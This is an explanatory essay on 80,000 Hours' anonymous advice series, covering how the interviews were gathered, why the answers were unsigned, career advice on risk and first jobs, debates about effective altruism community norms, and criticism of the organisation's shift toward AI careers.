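# 80,000 Hours' anonymous advice series on careers, community norms and AI

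## How the series was made and why the answers are unsigned

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a career, is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement and community that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. 80,000 Hours says it introduces more of the people who get involved in EA than any other source except personal contact, and that over 1,000 people have told it they significantly changed their career plans after engaging with it.

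Between October 2019 and June 2020, 80,000 Hours published fifteen posts of anonymous interview answers. The questions ranged from how talented people fail at work to what is wrong with EA and with 80,000 Hours itself. The organisation has since published anonymous answers about jobs that make AI systems more capable and about biosecurity, the effort to protect people from dangerous pathogens.

### From one reader's list to fifteen instalments

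The series grew out of one person's list of advice. In April 2019, a reader whose career the staff thought had done a lot of good, and who preferred to stay anonymous, gave them what became 80,000 Hours' *Career advice I wish I’d been given when I was young*. It was meant mainly for people sympathetic to EA and interested in public policy. The author recommended building a résumé out of several part-time projects at once, writing out of the blue to thinkers they admired, and being pleasant, since social capital matters more than merit in Washington. Most of the author's own projects in their thirties each took about a tenth of their time, and about half were unpaid. They also warned against anything that might delay a security clearance.

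The list disagreed in places with the organisation's usual views, which the editors said was part of what made it interesting. The author worried that EA was moving too heavily into AI work. They doubted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) because few people can earn as much money as they could direct by working for a foundation or government agency. They had once spent years cutting their living costs to give more away, but later concluded that most of those efforts would not have been worth it if they had valued their time at just $20 an hour. They also thought EA might overemphasise "personal fit", having themselves "settled for tolerable jobs that seem important".

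Readers liked the list, and 80,000 Hours decided to interview more people. The first instalment, which 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* dates to 3 October 2019, asked for good career advice that people would not want their names on. Six more appeared by the end of the year. After the sixth, 80,000 Hours announced the project on the EA Forum, the community's discussion site, and asked readers to suggest questions for any future round. The early instalments dealt mostly with careers and success. Four of the last five asked about EA directly, and the fifteenth, in June 2020, covered six remaining questions, bringing the total to 23. On 5 June, 80,000 Hours also released *What anonymous contributors think about important life and career questions* (2020), an audio selection with a few answers to each of ten of the 23 questions.

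80,000 Hours' AI article, *Anonymous advice*, came more than two years later. It prints eleven written answers on whether people who want to reduce the risks from AI should take jobs that advance AI. It was published no later than 20 December 2022, according to a podcast list on LanguaTalk. Perrin Walker read the answers aloud in a half-hour episode of 80,000 Hours' second podcast, *80k After Hours*, dated 20 January 2023. Benjamin Hilton, who worked on the article, has described it as part of "our anonymous advice series", so the label covers collections made in different ways.

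80,000 Hours' "Anonymous advice" archive also has an item from February 2024. This is very probably the first part of a four-part biosecurity series. In that part, Anemone Franz and Tessa Alexanian present fourteen experts' answers about misconceptions in the field. The other three parts cover AI's effect on biosecurity, the handling of dangerous information, and neglected ways to prepare for pandemics.

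### How the interviews became text

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, the page that collects the 2019–2020 instalments, briefly describes the method. Staff chose interviewees whose work they admired. Many, though not all, shared the organisation's longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and some worked on problems that the organisation considers particularly important. The interviewees gave their answers aloud, usually without preparation. Staff then transcribed the answers, sometimes changed the tone or wording, checked those changes with the speaker, and published excerpts.

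The speakers approved the edited wording, but it is not always their own, so readers should not put much weight on exact phrases. The answers are also mostly first thoughts. Someone asked on the spot for academia's biggest flaw may name a different one than they would after a week's reflection. 80,000 Hours looked for interviewees with impressive careers so far, which biases the selection because it tends to leave out people who made the same choices and did badly.

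It is unclear how many people took part. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said only that it had "a larger number of people" than the one behind the April list, and it gave no figure on the collection page or in its closing summary. For the AI article, it asked 22 people and eleven replied. For biosecurity, it said "more than a dozen". The AI contributors wrote their own answers, which 80,000 Hours printed in full with minor edits for clarity.

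### The case for leaving names off

80,000 Hours gives two reasons for publishing the answers anonymously. Many successful people have thoughts they would rather not share under their own names, for example because some readers would mistake a personal opinion for the official position of the speaker's organisation. The staff also wanted to show how much reasonable people disagree, and they included advice that some staff members disagreed with, "sometimes very strongly".

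Some answers in the last instalment, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, support the claim about withheld opinions. Interviewers asked whether people felt obliged to support any myths in public and whether they held philosophical views they would hesitate to state. One respondent feels pushed to describe climate change as a major threat of global catastrophe. They think it is hard to justify putting climate work first if the aim is to improve the long-run future, but they argue this in public much less vigorously than they believe they should. They think a few people say it openly and many more believe it. Another respondent talks up their own field and finds it hard to tell the people around them that they are considering leaving it. A third thinks internet mobs are often too harsh on people who have done something bad, and expects to be attacked for saying so.

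These three describe pressure from colleagues, the public or a source they don't state, and none mentions worrying about being mistaken for a spokesperson. 80,000 Hours gave that worry only as an example, so this doesn't contradict its explanation, but fear of social disapproval looks like at least as common a motive in this instalment.

Other respondents keep quiet for reasons that anonymity does little to address. One considers factory farming "a moral abomination" and says so if asked directly, but avoids raising it with newcomers to EA because they visibly stop listening once animals come up. Another thinks it may be true that curing tuberculosis matters more than helping hurricane victims, but would not say it because listeners would conclude that the speaker did not care about hurricanes. In both cases, the audience would react the same way to an unsigned remark. A third respondent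 believes they know what is going on in several matters but has said nothing publicly, because being wrong would be damaging. The published answer does not identify those matters.

Much of the material is mild. When interviewers asked for the worst advice people commonly give, the replies included "follow your passion" and saying yes to everything. Many answers to the series' opening question, about advice people would not sign, are just as ordinary. These answers are probably unsigned because 80,000 Hours offered anonymity to the whole group, so a missing name doesn't mean that a particular speaker needed protection or was saying something daring.

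Signed interviews could also display disagreement, and readers would learn more from them because they could see who was on each side. Anonymity helps only where people would otherwise have stayed silent or softened their answers, as they plausibly would when criticising the host. In the February instalment of 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), which covers the organisation's own flaws, one respondent complains of a "crazy" attitude that EA has about ten legitimate career paths, and says there are dozens. 80,000 Hours placed that remark at the top of the post.

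### Two other unsigned collections

Anonymous feedback had been published in EA before. In 2017 Rob Bensinger, an employee of MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, asked people over social media what they would change about the EA community if they could do it by magic. He posted paraphrases of many of the anonymous replies. He wanted less filtered feedback, but acknowledged that anonymity removes some of the incentives to be honest, compassionate, thorough and precise, along with some of those that keep people from speaking their minds. He said it also makes it easier to criticise friends and to spread a one-sided story before the other party can respond. To reduce that risk, he showed some comments to other people before posting, especially comments that named someone, and edited responses into the same comment so that readers would see both.

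Bensinger could not verify who most of his respondents were, or rule out that one person had sent in a whole batch. 80,000 Hours did not have this problem because it chose its interviewees and spoke to them. But Bensinger did ask people to state how involved they were in EA, and a number did, including one who was leading a student group that was not going well and another who used to work for an EA-associated organisation. He also urged anyone repeating the exercise to ask what the community was doing right. None of the fifteen instalments in the 80,000 Hours series has that question in its title, while two have titles about the biggest flaws.

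About ten people who published a long critique of EA in early 2023 had more to fear. They had written most of it before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a major source of EA funding, and published it afterwards. They stayed anonymous because they thought they could lose their careers, their access to EA spaces and any future grants if they criticized EA openly. They argued that a few closely connected funders paid for much of the work in EA, so a person who offended one might be turned down by the others. Most of them were living on insecure grant-funded work, or on savings while they applied for more grants.

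80,000 Hours does not mention retaliation among its reasons for anonymity. Its interviewees were established people and may have had less to lose, though readers cannot be sure without knowing who paid them. The 2023 critics also hid their names from everyone outside their own group, whereas the interviewees were known to 80,000 Hours, which has a good deal of influence over careers in EA. This difference matters most for the questions about EA and about 80,000 Hours. Anyone with the critics' worries would have had reason to hold back in the interview, so the series may be missing some of the sharpest complaints.

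### What anonymity costs the reader

When 80,000 Hours reposted the closing summary on the EA Forum, one commenter found it hard to know how much weight to give the advice without some idea of the speaker's cause area, organisation, type of role and engagement with EA. For example, 80,000 Hours found a recurring theme in the interviews that quantitative degrees are often better. That would be more persuasive from a historian than from a mathematician, and at least one respondent admits to talking up their own field. Such conflicts of interest are ordinary, and readers can usually allow for them, but only if they know about them.

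It is also hard to count how many interviewees held a given view. The instalments group answers under short topical headings without identifying the speakers, so two answers that seem to support each other may come from one person. In the summary, 80,000 Hours lists twelve recurring themes without saying how many people raised each. It links to six responses on a further theme, the difficulty of giving general career advice, but these could come from fewer than six people. Because the total number of interviewees is unknown, even a reliable count would not show how common a view was among them.

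The later collections give readers more context for the anonymous answers. The AI article numbers its contributors and keeps each answer whole, so readers can follow one person's reasoning from start to finish. Franz and Alexanian report that their biosecurity experts include policymakers in national governments, grantmakers at foundations, and researchers in universities and companies. They say that all are at least mid-career and that only some identify with EA. A similar description would have helped readers of the 2019–2020 interviews without exposing anyone.

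80,000 Hours advised readers never to "put much weight on any single piece of advice", and added that its own views and those of its interviewees would often be mistaken. This is sensible, but a reader who follows it will look for agreement across many answers, which is hard to establish when nobody outside 80,000 Hours can tell the speakers apart.

Another commenter on the forum asked whether the series had substantially changed the views of the organisation's staff. The staff did not reply in the thread. 80,000 Hours comes closest to answering in the post itself, where it writes that the project had underlined the need to be careful when giving advice in its own name.

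## Career advice: risk, early jobs and when to move on

Most of the early instalments deal with choices people face at the start of a career, such as how much risk to take, what to look for in a first job and how soon to leave it. Respondents gave opposing answers, but some of them had very different people in mind.

### Whether talented people are too cautious

One recurring theme in 80,000 Hours' closing summary is that talented people in EA should usually embrace risk. A respondent in the instalment on risk makes the fullest argument for this, starting with money. An extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so people often turn down gambles that would raise their income on average. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being.

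Suppose one job pays a guaranteed $40,000 and another has an even chance of paying $20,000 or $70,000. The second job pays $45,000 on average, but a person with logarithmic utility would value it the same as a guaranteed salary of about $37,400 (the square root of 20,000 × 70,000). They would take the first job, because halving their pay would lower their utility more than raising it by three quarters would increase it.

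Someone who plans to give the money to charity should instead compare the average payoffs and choose the gamble. A charity can usually do about as much good with the last thousand dollars of a donation as with the first, provided the donation is small compared with the charity's budget.

The respondent thinks people in EA are too cautious with their careers for a similar reason, except that the reward is social. Someone who does a bit of good is well regarded and feels useful, while someone who takes a 1-in-20 chance of a huge impact will probably just waste their time. The respondent doesn't find that prospect appealing either, and so expects too few people to try it.

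If failure achieves nothing, a 1-in-20 chance beats a sure result only when success is worth more than 20 times as much. If success is worth 15 times as much, the gamble is worth, on average, three quarters of the sure result. The odds are also hard to know, and someone whose real chance is 1 in 50 needs a success worth more than 50 times the sure result. In 80,000 Hours' first instalment, one respondent recommends "delusional optimism" because believing in success might raise a 2% chance to 5 or 6%. Anyone who takes this advice should first work out whether the gamble is worth taking.

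The argument is stronger for a group. A respondent in 80,000 Hours' instalment on overrated things suggests that EA might do best with a sizeable share of its members in careers that succeed one time in ten or twenty. If 20 people each take an independent 1-in-20 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%, and with 100 people it is over 99%. Each person will still probably fail, so the respondent wants the community to respect people who may have nothing to show for ten years of work.

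Other respondents argue that failure hurts talented people less than they fear. Colleagues will recommend an exceptional person for other jobs. In the US, a graduate can spend two years on a bad startup idea and still get into a top law or business school, after which nobody cares about the startup. However, a respondent in the first instalment regards law and business school as two or three years of waiting, and advises against them by default for people who aren't sure they need the degree.

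Several respondents had reservations about taking risks:

- **Savings.** High-risk careers are frightening for working-class people with nothing to fall back on, and people do better work when they have money in the bank and health insurance.
- **Academia.** It is already a risky career, and a student who leaves, or tells their adviser that they might, will find it hard to get back in.
- **Government.** People who want influence there need mainstream credentials and connections first. One respondent tells law graduates that the worst thing they could do is work for a standard nonprofit.

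The point about savings only limits who the argument applies to. The salary example treats one year's pay as all the money a person has. Someone who could count on another $1.5 million over their lifetime, and could spread their spending across those years, would value the same one-year gamble at about $44,800, close to its average payout. One respondent reasons this way about investing and concludes that young people should be nearly indifferent to risk. But someone who needs this month's pay for this month's rent can't spread their spending like that. The respondent who raised the problem agrees that people should be less risk-averse if they can, and wants the rest of the community to help those who can't. Another makes exceptions for people with poor health or a family to support.

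The warning about academia is also a limit, because it covers careers that are hard to re-enter. The advice about government sounds more like a disagreement, but the same speaker asks why people with other aims wouldn't take a risky option with a huge reward. A mainstream political career can itself be a long shot. The respondent who wants more people in such careers describes a politician who spends years on local parks for some chance of a cabinet post. That politician risks achieving very little, but may never have to worry about rent. The argument from diminishing returns is mainly about the risk of achieving little.

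One respondent comes closest to directly challenging the view that people are too cautious. They think people misjudge which choices are risky. They have seen people in EA leave a good job for a better title at a start-up that failed two years later, and then find they couldn't go back. They have also seen people refuse to move when they had little to lose. If both mistakes are equally common, people aren't too cautious overall, but none of the respondents gives figures. One says that people who are fairly neutral about risk seem to have done well, but successful interviewees probably know more people whose gambles paid off.

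### What a first job is for

80,000 Hours uses "career capital" to mean the skills, connections, credentials and savings that put a person in a better position to do good later. One respondent in the first instalment recommends taking the most impressive job available, meaning one with a lot of responsibility that would impress sharp people who understood what it involved, whoever the employer is. The respondent thinks this is a better rule for young people than taking the job with the most impact, though they also want people to be on track to work on a good cause. A respondent in the instalment on overrated things thinks choosing a job for its first-year impact may even tend to lead people to the wrong one. The people this respondent considers most successful often needed five to 20 years before they could do much that was useful.

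The same instalment contains the opposite advice, that most people should go straight from college into "direct work", meaning work on the problem itself. The speaker has seen people go into consulting or banking because they felt pressured to get "a real job", and then start almost from scratch when they left. One critic thinks consulting makes people worse thinkers, who care more about style and not offending anyone.

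People who postpone having an impact may also never get round to it. In the instalment on failure, 80,000 Hours quotes a respondent who has seen this happen to lawyers. They plan to do unpaid work for a cause once they are established, find this very difficult, and donate a little instead. Then they have a family, realise how expensive a big city is, and stop donating much. Some feel trapped within five years of leaving law school. A respondent in the instalment on success advises anyone who might lose their commitment over time ("value drift", in EA terms) to prioritise impact in the near term.

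From informal observation, one respondent thinks that taking the job you have calculated will do the most good generally doesn't work, though many people do it. In the respondent's experience, people who try lots of things and focus on becoming capable and respected seem to do much better. But the respondent doesn't know how either group would have fared with the other's approach. Perhaps people who are already more capable, or have more money, find it easier to try lots of things.

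A person's chance of becoming outstanding also matters. In the instalment on mistakes, 80,000 Hours quotes someone who would rather be world-class at an unimportant job than an "okay" AI safety researcher, because AI companies and governments seek out people who have reached the top of something. They think this may take 30 to 80 good hours a week, 45 to 50 weeks a year, for at least five years and often ten to 20. The total ranges from 6,750 hours to 80,000, the length of the full career that 80,000 Hours is named after. Most people are therefore choosing between a good chance of being okay at the important job and a small chance of being world-class at the unimportant one.

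Respondents also disagree about how early to specialise. One regrets not specialising sooner and envies an acquaintance who had made a name for himself before university. In the instalment on regrets, a respondent who did "wildly different things" says the most successful people they know developed expertise in one area. In the instalment on failure, a respondent who moved between fields for years now wants junior researchers to pick one area for at least three years instead of switching every six months.

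Those who favour exploring point out that people know little at the start. One respondent began with too narrow an idea of what they were good at. In 80,000 Hours' instalment on bad habits, another wants people to build general ability and keep many options open, because a small number of people came up with most of EA's beliefs about AI and few others have checked them. This is a stronger argument against specialising in a cause than in a skill, since a good statistician can move to a new problem if the old one turns out to matter less. The respondent who asks for three years in one area still expects people to shift their focus slightly every few years. Someone could explore for a year or two, then specialise for three, and still follow most of this advice.

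In 2019, one respondent named five organisations as great places to work early in a career: the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, the technology and security think tank CSET, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The respondent thought a newcomer would learn a lot about AI or effective altruism there and build career capital. They did not discuss whether working at an AI company might do harm, the subject of 80,000 Hours' later AI article.

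This respondent's next choice was almost any credible startup, and after that any job with a surprising amount of responsibility. They considered hedge funds, consulting and Google "pretty decent". Another respondent thinks a large, reputable institution is rarely a better choice than a less established one with great people to learn from. The main argument for established institutions comes from the person who advises law graduates, and applies to people who want to influence government.

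### How long to stay

80,000 Hours' closing summary opens with two answers that seem to contradict each other. In the first, from the instalment on failure, a respondent says that people in EA are too "jumpy". They overestimate how good a new project will be and underestimate what they lose by switching, when they could be getting increasing returns from sticking with one thing. The respondent thinks people should take a job expecting to do it for several years, and be very reluctant to leave if it is going pretty well. The respondent knows people who weren't that good at first and became excellent by persisting.

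In the second answer, from the instalment on mistakes, the respondent thinks people should start looking for a better fit as soon as they take a job. They should perhaps stay six months, so that their employer hasn't completely wasted its time training them. If they find after a year that they don't enjoy the work or aren't suited to it, they should move on, and everyone should help them find something else. Early in their own career, the respondent had to do work that was necessary but draining, and nobody tried to find out what they were good at.

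The first respondent is mostly talking about people whose jobs are going well, and the second about people in the wrong job. But the first would tell someone who neither hates nor enjoys their job to stay, while the second would tell them to leave. They also differ on what a bad start shows. If people who start out mediocre can become excellent, six months is too short to judge ability, though it may be enough to find out whether the work is miserable.

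Some evidence suggests that people need to try a job to find out whether it suits them. *How to get good at something useful*, a set of chapters in 80,000 Hours' current career guide, cites a review of hundreds of studies of how employers select people. The best method, the structured interview, had a correlation of only 0.42 with job performance, accounting for about 18% of the variation. But these studies can't show how long someone should try a job before giving up.

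Other answers make the decision to move on less daunting. One respondent in the bad habits instalment says almost no opportunity is a person's only chance to do something valuable. Another, in the failure instalment, recommends keeping good alternatives available, because hard work is easier to bear when you know you can leave. Staying can do serious harm to people who are forcing themselves to carry on. One respondent thinks perhaps more than half of the avoidable loss of potential they have seen came from people who worked too hard for too long and then couldn't continue.

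### Advice for people who err in opposite directions

Some respondents doubt that general career advice can work. One says in the first instalment that they were right to take no holiday at one point in their life and right to take three weeks at another. Some people leave jobs too hastily and others stay far too long, so readers have to work out which they are. Another respondent thinks everyone puts too much weight on career advice, and wouldn't feel safe if someone relied heavily on their exact words. Under the heading "Don't listen too much to anyone’s advice", 80,000 Hours printed the advice to take the most impressive job available.

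Telling everyone to take more risks helps people who are too cautious but harms those who are too bold, so it makes sense only if most people are too cautious, as supporters of the advice believe. A respondent in 80,000 Hours' instalment on life advice suggests that before following advice, people should ask whether their past mistakes came from taking too much risk or too little. The respondent says they can accurately predict how they will later criticise their current behaviour, but only if they deliberately ask themselves. Such self-assessment may not work for everyone. For example, respondents in the risk instalment think that many exceptional people don't realise how good they are, and that people from poor backgrounds are slow to notice that they have become more secure.

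80,000 Hours still gives general advice, but it now warns against both neglecting career capital and spending too long building it. Its *New series on building skills* (2024) said that many readers had undervalued career capital and concentrated on having an impact right away. The current guide, which was also published in May 2026 as Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, still tells people to invest in themselves. But its chapter on career capital also warns against spending years collecting generic credentials. For example, it says two years at the consulting firm Deloitte before joining a nonprofit would be worthwhile only if they led to a significantly more senior role at the nonprofit.

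The guide's advice now depends partly on AI. If AI is going to change everything within five years, people have less time to use whatever they learn. But 80,000 Hours calculates that it can still be worth spending one year to become 30% more productive for the next four, because that produces the equivalent of 5.2 years' work instead of five. An added 4% chance of losing interest in doing good altogether during the year out would cancel that benefit. The staff are aware of this danger and suggest that people stay involved by going to conferences, volunteering or donating 1% of their income.

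The guide is closest to the respondents who favour risk with something to fall back on. 80,000 Hours advises people to aim higher the longer their time horizon, and its overview of the guide recommends having an acceptable "plan Z" in case everything goes wrong. On changing jobs, it agrees with the respondent who wants people to move on, advising "If in doubt, quit" because people tend to stick with what they have already put time into. That could be right for most readers even if people in EA are too quick to change jobs, since the organisation's newsletter now has over 500,000 subscribers, most of them probably outside EA.

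For a first job, 80,000 Hours suggests considering small, growing organisations, but warns that many are dysfunctional. In its rough model, a junior employee has about a 1-in-15 chance of promotion within three years at an organisation that isn't growing, and about a 1-in-3 chance at one that doubles in size over that time. 80,000 Hours is less sure about the leading AI companies than the respondent who recommended two of them in 2019. Employees there gain a cutting-edge understanding of AI, but may also help accelerate its risks.

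## Community norms: conformity, candour, growth and diversity

Several of the later instalments are about how people in EA should treat each other and the public. Respondents often criticised colleagues and friends, and in one instalment they criticised 80,000 Hours, which was interviewing them.

### Whose opinions people hold

In 80,000 Hours' *What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community?*, a respondent says that when one respected member changes their mind, many others quickly do too. The respondent thinks this makes some sense if the person is smart and shares your values, but happens too often. Another complaint is that too many people trust some group to have thought everything through, when its views probably contain only a little wisdom.

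In the same instalment, a speaker urges more people to spend years working out their own view of how to improve the long-run future. Their model is the researcher Carl Shulman, and they can think of only about three others who might count. They say that academics have to write papers, which cover one narrow part of the problem, and that most research organisations are similar. They also think the community allows a few "super-geniuses" to form their own worldview but punishes anyone else who departs from its median opinion.

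This respondent is still "extremely pro peer-updating" (adjusting your beliefs towards those of people you respect), but worries about what happens when everyone does it. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they think independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the figure falls to 70%, and an outsider who polls the group will wrongly think that five people reached the same answer independently.

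Deference is more useful when people are deciding whether to act. In 80,000 Hours' *How should the effective altruism community think about diversity?*, a respondent wants weaker norms of updating towards peers' views in general but considers them very important for actions, "because otherwise you end up with unilateralists". Suppose ten people could each launch a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If they all follow their own judgement, there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. The project would almost never happen if each person held back when most of the others objected.

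People could therefore say what they think based on their own evidence and still defer to others before doing anything risky. But this works only if people face little social penalty for unusual opinions, and the respondent says that those who develop their own worldview can end up ostracised for their "crazy views".

One respondent is less keen on more people thinking about the big picture. They believe a few people do excellent big-picture work, but that doing anything valuable is very hard without exceptional talent. They often see write-ups that are too general, have few readers and change nobody's mind. The respondent who admires Shulman thinks plenty of people have the intellect for the work but fewer have the personality. Neither gives much evidence about how rare the ability is.

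Another complaint is that believing the arguments for longtermism has become a mark of status. The speaker says many people in EA think less of anyone who hasn't engaged with them or isn't convinced, and that a community that respects people less for disagreeing will "predictably be wrong about most things". A comment on a forum post by Todd from April 2020 gives a second-hand example. A former community organiser recalled someone who "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching. If many people do this, the community will look more convinced than it is.

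### Honesty and how much to volunteer

Nearly everyone in 80,000 Hours' *How honest & candid should high-profile people really be?* opposes lying, mostly on practical grounds. One respondent has watched people at big companies behave as though they were in *Game of Thrones*, and found two years later that they "just haven't gotten anywhere". The respondent thinks that dishonest people are much more obvious than they realise and that honest people earn trust, but allows for exceptions.

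But an observer can count only the schemers they notice, and a skilled deceiver will look like an honest person who did well. 80,000 Hours, for instance, held up Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, as a positive example until his company collapsed. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Another argument for honesty is that people who exaggerate can come to believe their own claims, even if nobody catches them. One respondent has seen advocates exaggerate to donors for so long that the advocates came to believe a pretty ineffective intervention was the best one available. Lawmakers and donors want certainty, so a campaigner can't easily say there is a 70% chance that a proposal is a good idea. The respondent thinks sounding certain may sometimes be worthwhile, despite the risk of self-deception.

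Respondents disagree more about what people should volunteer. Several want honest speakers to choose their words carefully, because tone and connotation also carry meaning. One thinks some contrarians deliberately accept a bigger social penalty than they need to, and calls this "an immoral principle" because it makes people less likely to accept important ideas. The same respondent thinks people who try not to anger anyone usually avoid much controversy.

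Another respondent is less optimistic. They know many people who were seriously harmed for making controversial public statements, even "somewhat considered" ones, about subjects such as animal rights, feminism and religion. Some received threats and had their lives ruined. This respondent dislikes deception and public relations, but can't ask prominent people to be completely open while the penalties are so high. If careful wording usually prevents such harm, anyone willing to take the trouble can be frank fairly safely, but otherwise many people will sensibly keep quiet and the public will hear mostly from those with little to lose.

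People also have reasons to keep quiet about others. Knowing that someone is far less competent than they claim is extremely useful, but publishing it can do that person unusual damage. One respondent adds that people stop confiding in anyone with a reputation for passing things on. This silence does more harm in a community that defers to its respected members, because few people will hear the doubts about them. Another respondent considers openness a form of altruism, since less successful people need honest accounts of how others succeeded.

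### How large the community should be

In 80,000 Hours' *Should the effective altruism community grow faster or slower?*, one respondent wants effective altruism (EA) to reach "100% of everybody". Almost none of the philanthropists they meet outside EA have heard of it, and they think it was a mistake to let EA Global, the community's main conference, become smaller than it was four years earlier. Another respondent wants EA to stay narrow because large movements are hard to manage and EA is still working out what it is. They would aim for people around the 90th percentile for altruism and the 99th for performance in their field.

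If the two traits were unrelated, one person in a thousand would have both, so even this narrow target would include more than five million adults worldwide. The respondent who wants to reach everyone describes the existing community as a few thousand people, so both respondents could support faster growth for a long time before they had to disagree about when to stop.

A third group would fix the culture first. One respondent wants a schoolteacher who gives 10% of their income to the Against Malaria Foundation to be told "We love you!" They say people can now feel worthless unless they work for one of a handful of organisations focused on the near-term arrival of advanced AI. Others find EA cold and dismissive, or worry that growth will make it even harder to get a job at an EA organisation. A respondent in the instalment on EA's flaws instead wants higher standards, such as giving 10% of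 one's income or about four hours a week. The schoolteacher would meet that standard, so a community could be both demanding and warm, but these two respondents would disagree about how to welcome someone who gives 1%.

One argument is that the right size for EA depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. If timelines are short, leaders have little time and shouldn't spend it building a mass movement. Their outreach would also tend to be deceptive, because it probably wouldn't mention that they expect the world as we know it to be gone in ten years. If timelines are long, EA should become a mass movement, since movements that don't pass on their ideas and expertise to younger people tend to disappear.

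The respondent says that uncertainty has left EA ambivalent, which is bad in some ways but may be better than committing to one strategy. A compromise is sensible if a little outreach brings in the people who are easiest to persuade. But if a mass movement can't sustain itself below a certain size, half the effort may achieve very little.

The worry about deception applies only if leaders hide what they expect. 80,000 Hours now talks directly to a mass audience about AI. Its October 2025 video about an incident involving the chatbot Grok had over three million views by the time of its *Half-year update* for late 2025. People who think time is short can evidently reach the public without hiding that view, although watching a video takes much less commitment than joining a movement.

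### Who is missing

Respondents often mean different things by "diversity". One separates differences of outlook from differences of race and gender, and thinks the two are "at best weakly correlated", so recruiting more women wouldn't necessarily bring in more historians, economists or conservatives.

The most common reason given for wanting more demographic diversity is a snowball effect. Newcomers who see nobody like themselves are more likely to leave, which makes the next group of newcomers more likely to leave too. One respondent says that when they are the only member of their group in a room, they feel they are representing it, and the stress makes their contributions worse. This respondent has been asked "what are you doing here?" at EA events, once when they were a speaker, and has come very close to leaving.

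80,000 Hours' own staffing fits this pattern, though the numbers are tiny. According to its *Our mistakes* page, the organisation first identified its team's lack of diversity as a problem in 2014, when its full-time core staff included three white men. By the end of 2017, the core staff included seven white men, despite efforts to find other candidates, though its freelancers had become more diverse.

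Some community norms also exclude people with less money. A respondent points out that advice not to give locally is easy to follow if your family is comfortable, but much harder if relatives depend on you. Advice to take career risks and the expectation that people will have been to university have a similar effect.

Another respondent argues that a lack of diversity is evidence that something is wrong, because the alternative is to believe that EA's ideas don't appeal to women or racial minorities. But a group that began among male philosophers could stay mostly male through the snowball effect alone, even if its ideas appealed equally to everyone. It would still be losing talented people, so this possibility changes the diagnosis more than the case for doing something.

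One respondent supports demographic diversity, but not because of the common argument that it is the best way to get a wide range of perspectives, which they reject. They think an organisation can easily mistake its own habits for merit. If everyone argues aggressively, people who shut down in arguments do badly, and nobody notices what they could have offered. In the respondent's view, recruiting people who are visibly different makes such biases harder to ignore. Another respondent wants each group to do a share of the work on diversity that matches its size, because organisations often leave this work to their few women and minority members.

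In a 2017 survey of the EA community, 682 people placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 35 on the right or centre-right, a ratio of about 19 to 1. One respondent who argues for more political diversity worries that EA may miss causes that conservatives would notice. For example, if fetuses mattered as much as people who have been born, abortion would be the biggest cause of death in the US. The respondent thinks a lack of older people limits EA's growth even more than the political imbalance does, and suspects that some older people stay away in case a scandal damages their reputation.

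Another respondent is less troubled by uniform opinions, since a group formed around certain beliefs will naturally select for people who hold them, and it can test its ideas by talking to outsiders. But they object to excluding people who agree with the ideas. Their answer would reassure someone worried about the shortage of conservatives, but not the speaker whom people took for an intruder.

### Criticism of 80,000 Hours and its move to AI

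80,000 Hours also published complaints about itself, including the remark about ten legitimate career paths. In the instalment on its flaws, respondents thought its method of ranking careers hid good options. A path that only three people could follow isn't worth researching, so the best career for a particular person might never appear on a list. One respondent would instead start with a goal, such as getting AI built safely, and ask who is needed to achieve it. The answer would include managers, communicators and government staff as well as researchers.

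Others called 80,000 Hours elitist. They knew competent people who gave a lot of money but felt that the organisation had nothing to say to them. One respondent would accept a service only for elite candidates, but thought public articles shouldn't leave readers believing they had nothing to contribute. Another wanted a massive expansion aimed at the most influential US campuses, with ten staff each covering ten campuses.

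Some people also worried that readers took the advice "as gospel", and that those who cared most about global poverty or animals would leave demoralised. In early 2020, 80,000 Hours polled several highly engaged members of the community. They thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, two to five times more highly than its staff did. The staff were reluctant to publish a blunt correction because a similar post about earning to give had spread a much stronger message than they intended.

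In his April 2020 post, Todd said that about half the organisation's effort went on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% or better chance of entering a "priority path", a career it ranked among the most valuable. About 20% went on a wider range of roles and problems. Some readers felt they had come for general advice on doing good and been steered towards a cause chosen in advance. Todd replied that promoting causes the staff didn't consider top priorities would itself mislead readers, and that he would rather specialists in poverty or animal welfare advised on those fields.

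80,000 Hours has since become much narrower. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online, set a higher bar for non-AI jobs on its job board, and referred readers to groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It justified the change by saying that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. In early 2026 it kept the strategy but changed the timeframe to "within the next decade", saying that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

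80,000 Hours (2026) describes the organisation as focused on "existential-scale" problems caused by advanced AI, but still "cause-neutral", meaning it would change its focus if it no longer thought these problems were the most pressing. In late November 2026, 16 of the 19 latest items on its new-releases page were about AI and the other three were about the organisation itself.

This strengthens the complaint about non-longtermists. Global health and factory farming still appear in the site's menu, but someone who cares most about them will find little new research there. But newcomers can more easily see what 80,000 Hours wants them to work on, which partly addresses the complaint about being misled.

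The range of careers has changed less obviously. The list has nine AI-focused paths and eight others, including journalism and US electoral politics. Recent episodes also encourage people to investigate AI companies, campaign against their misconduct or start new oversight bodies. This resembles the suggestion to pick a goal and ask what it needs, but almost all of the new work serves one goal.

The charge of elitism still has some force. 80,000 Hours says it wants people "unusually high in ability", though it has raised the upper limit of its target age range to 45. In 2020 it could speak to only about a fifth of the people who applied for advice, but it now also offers a free AI career adviser that anyone can use. A flight attendant can get an answer, but may still think the organisation mainly wants other people.

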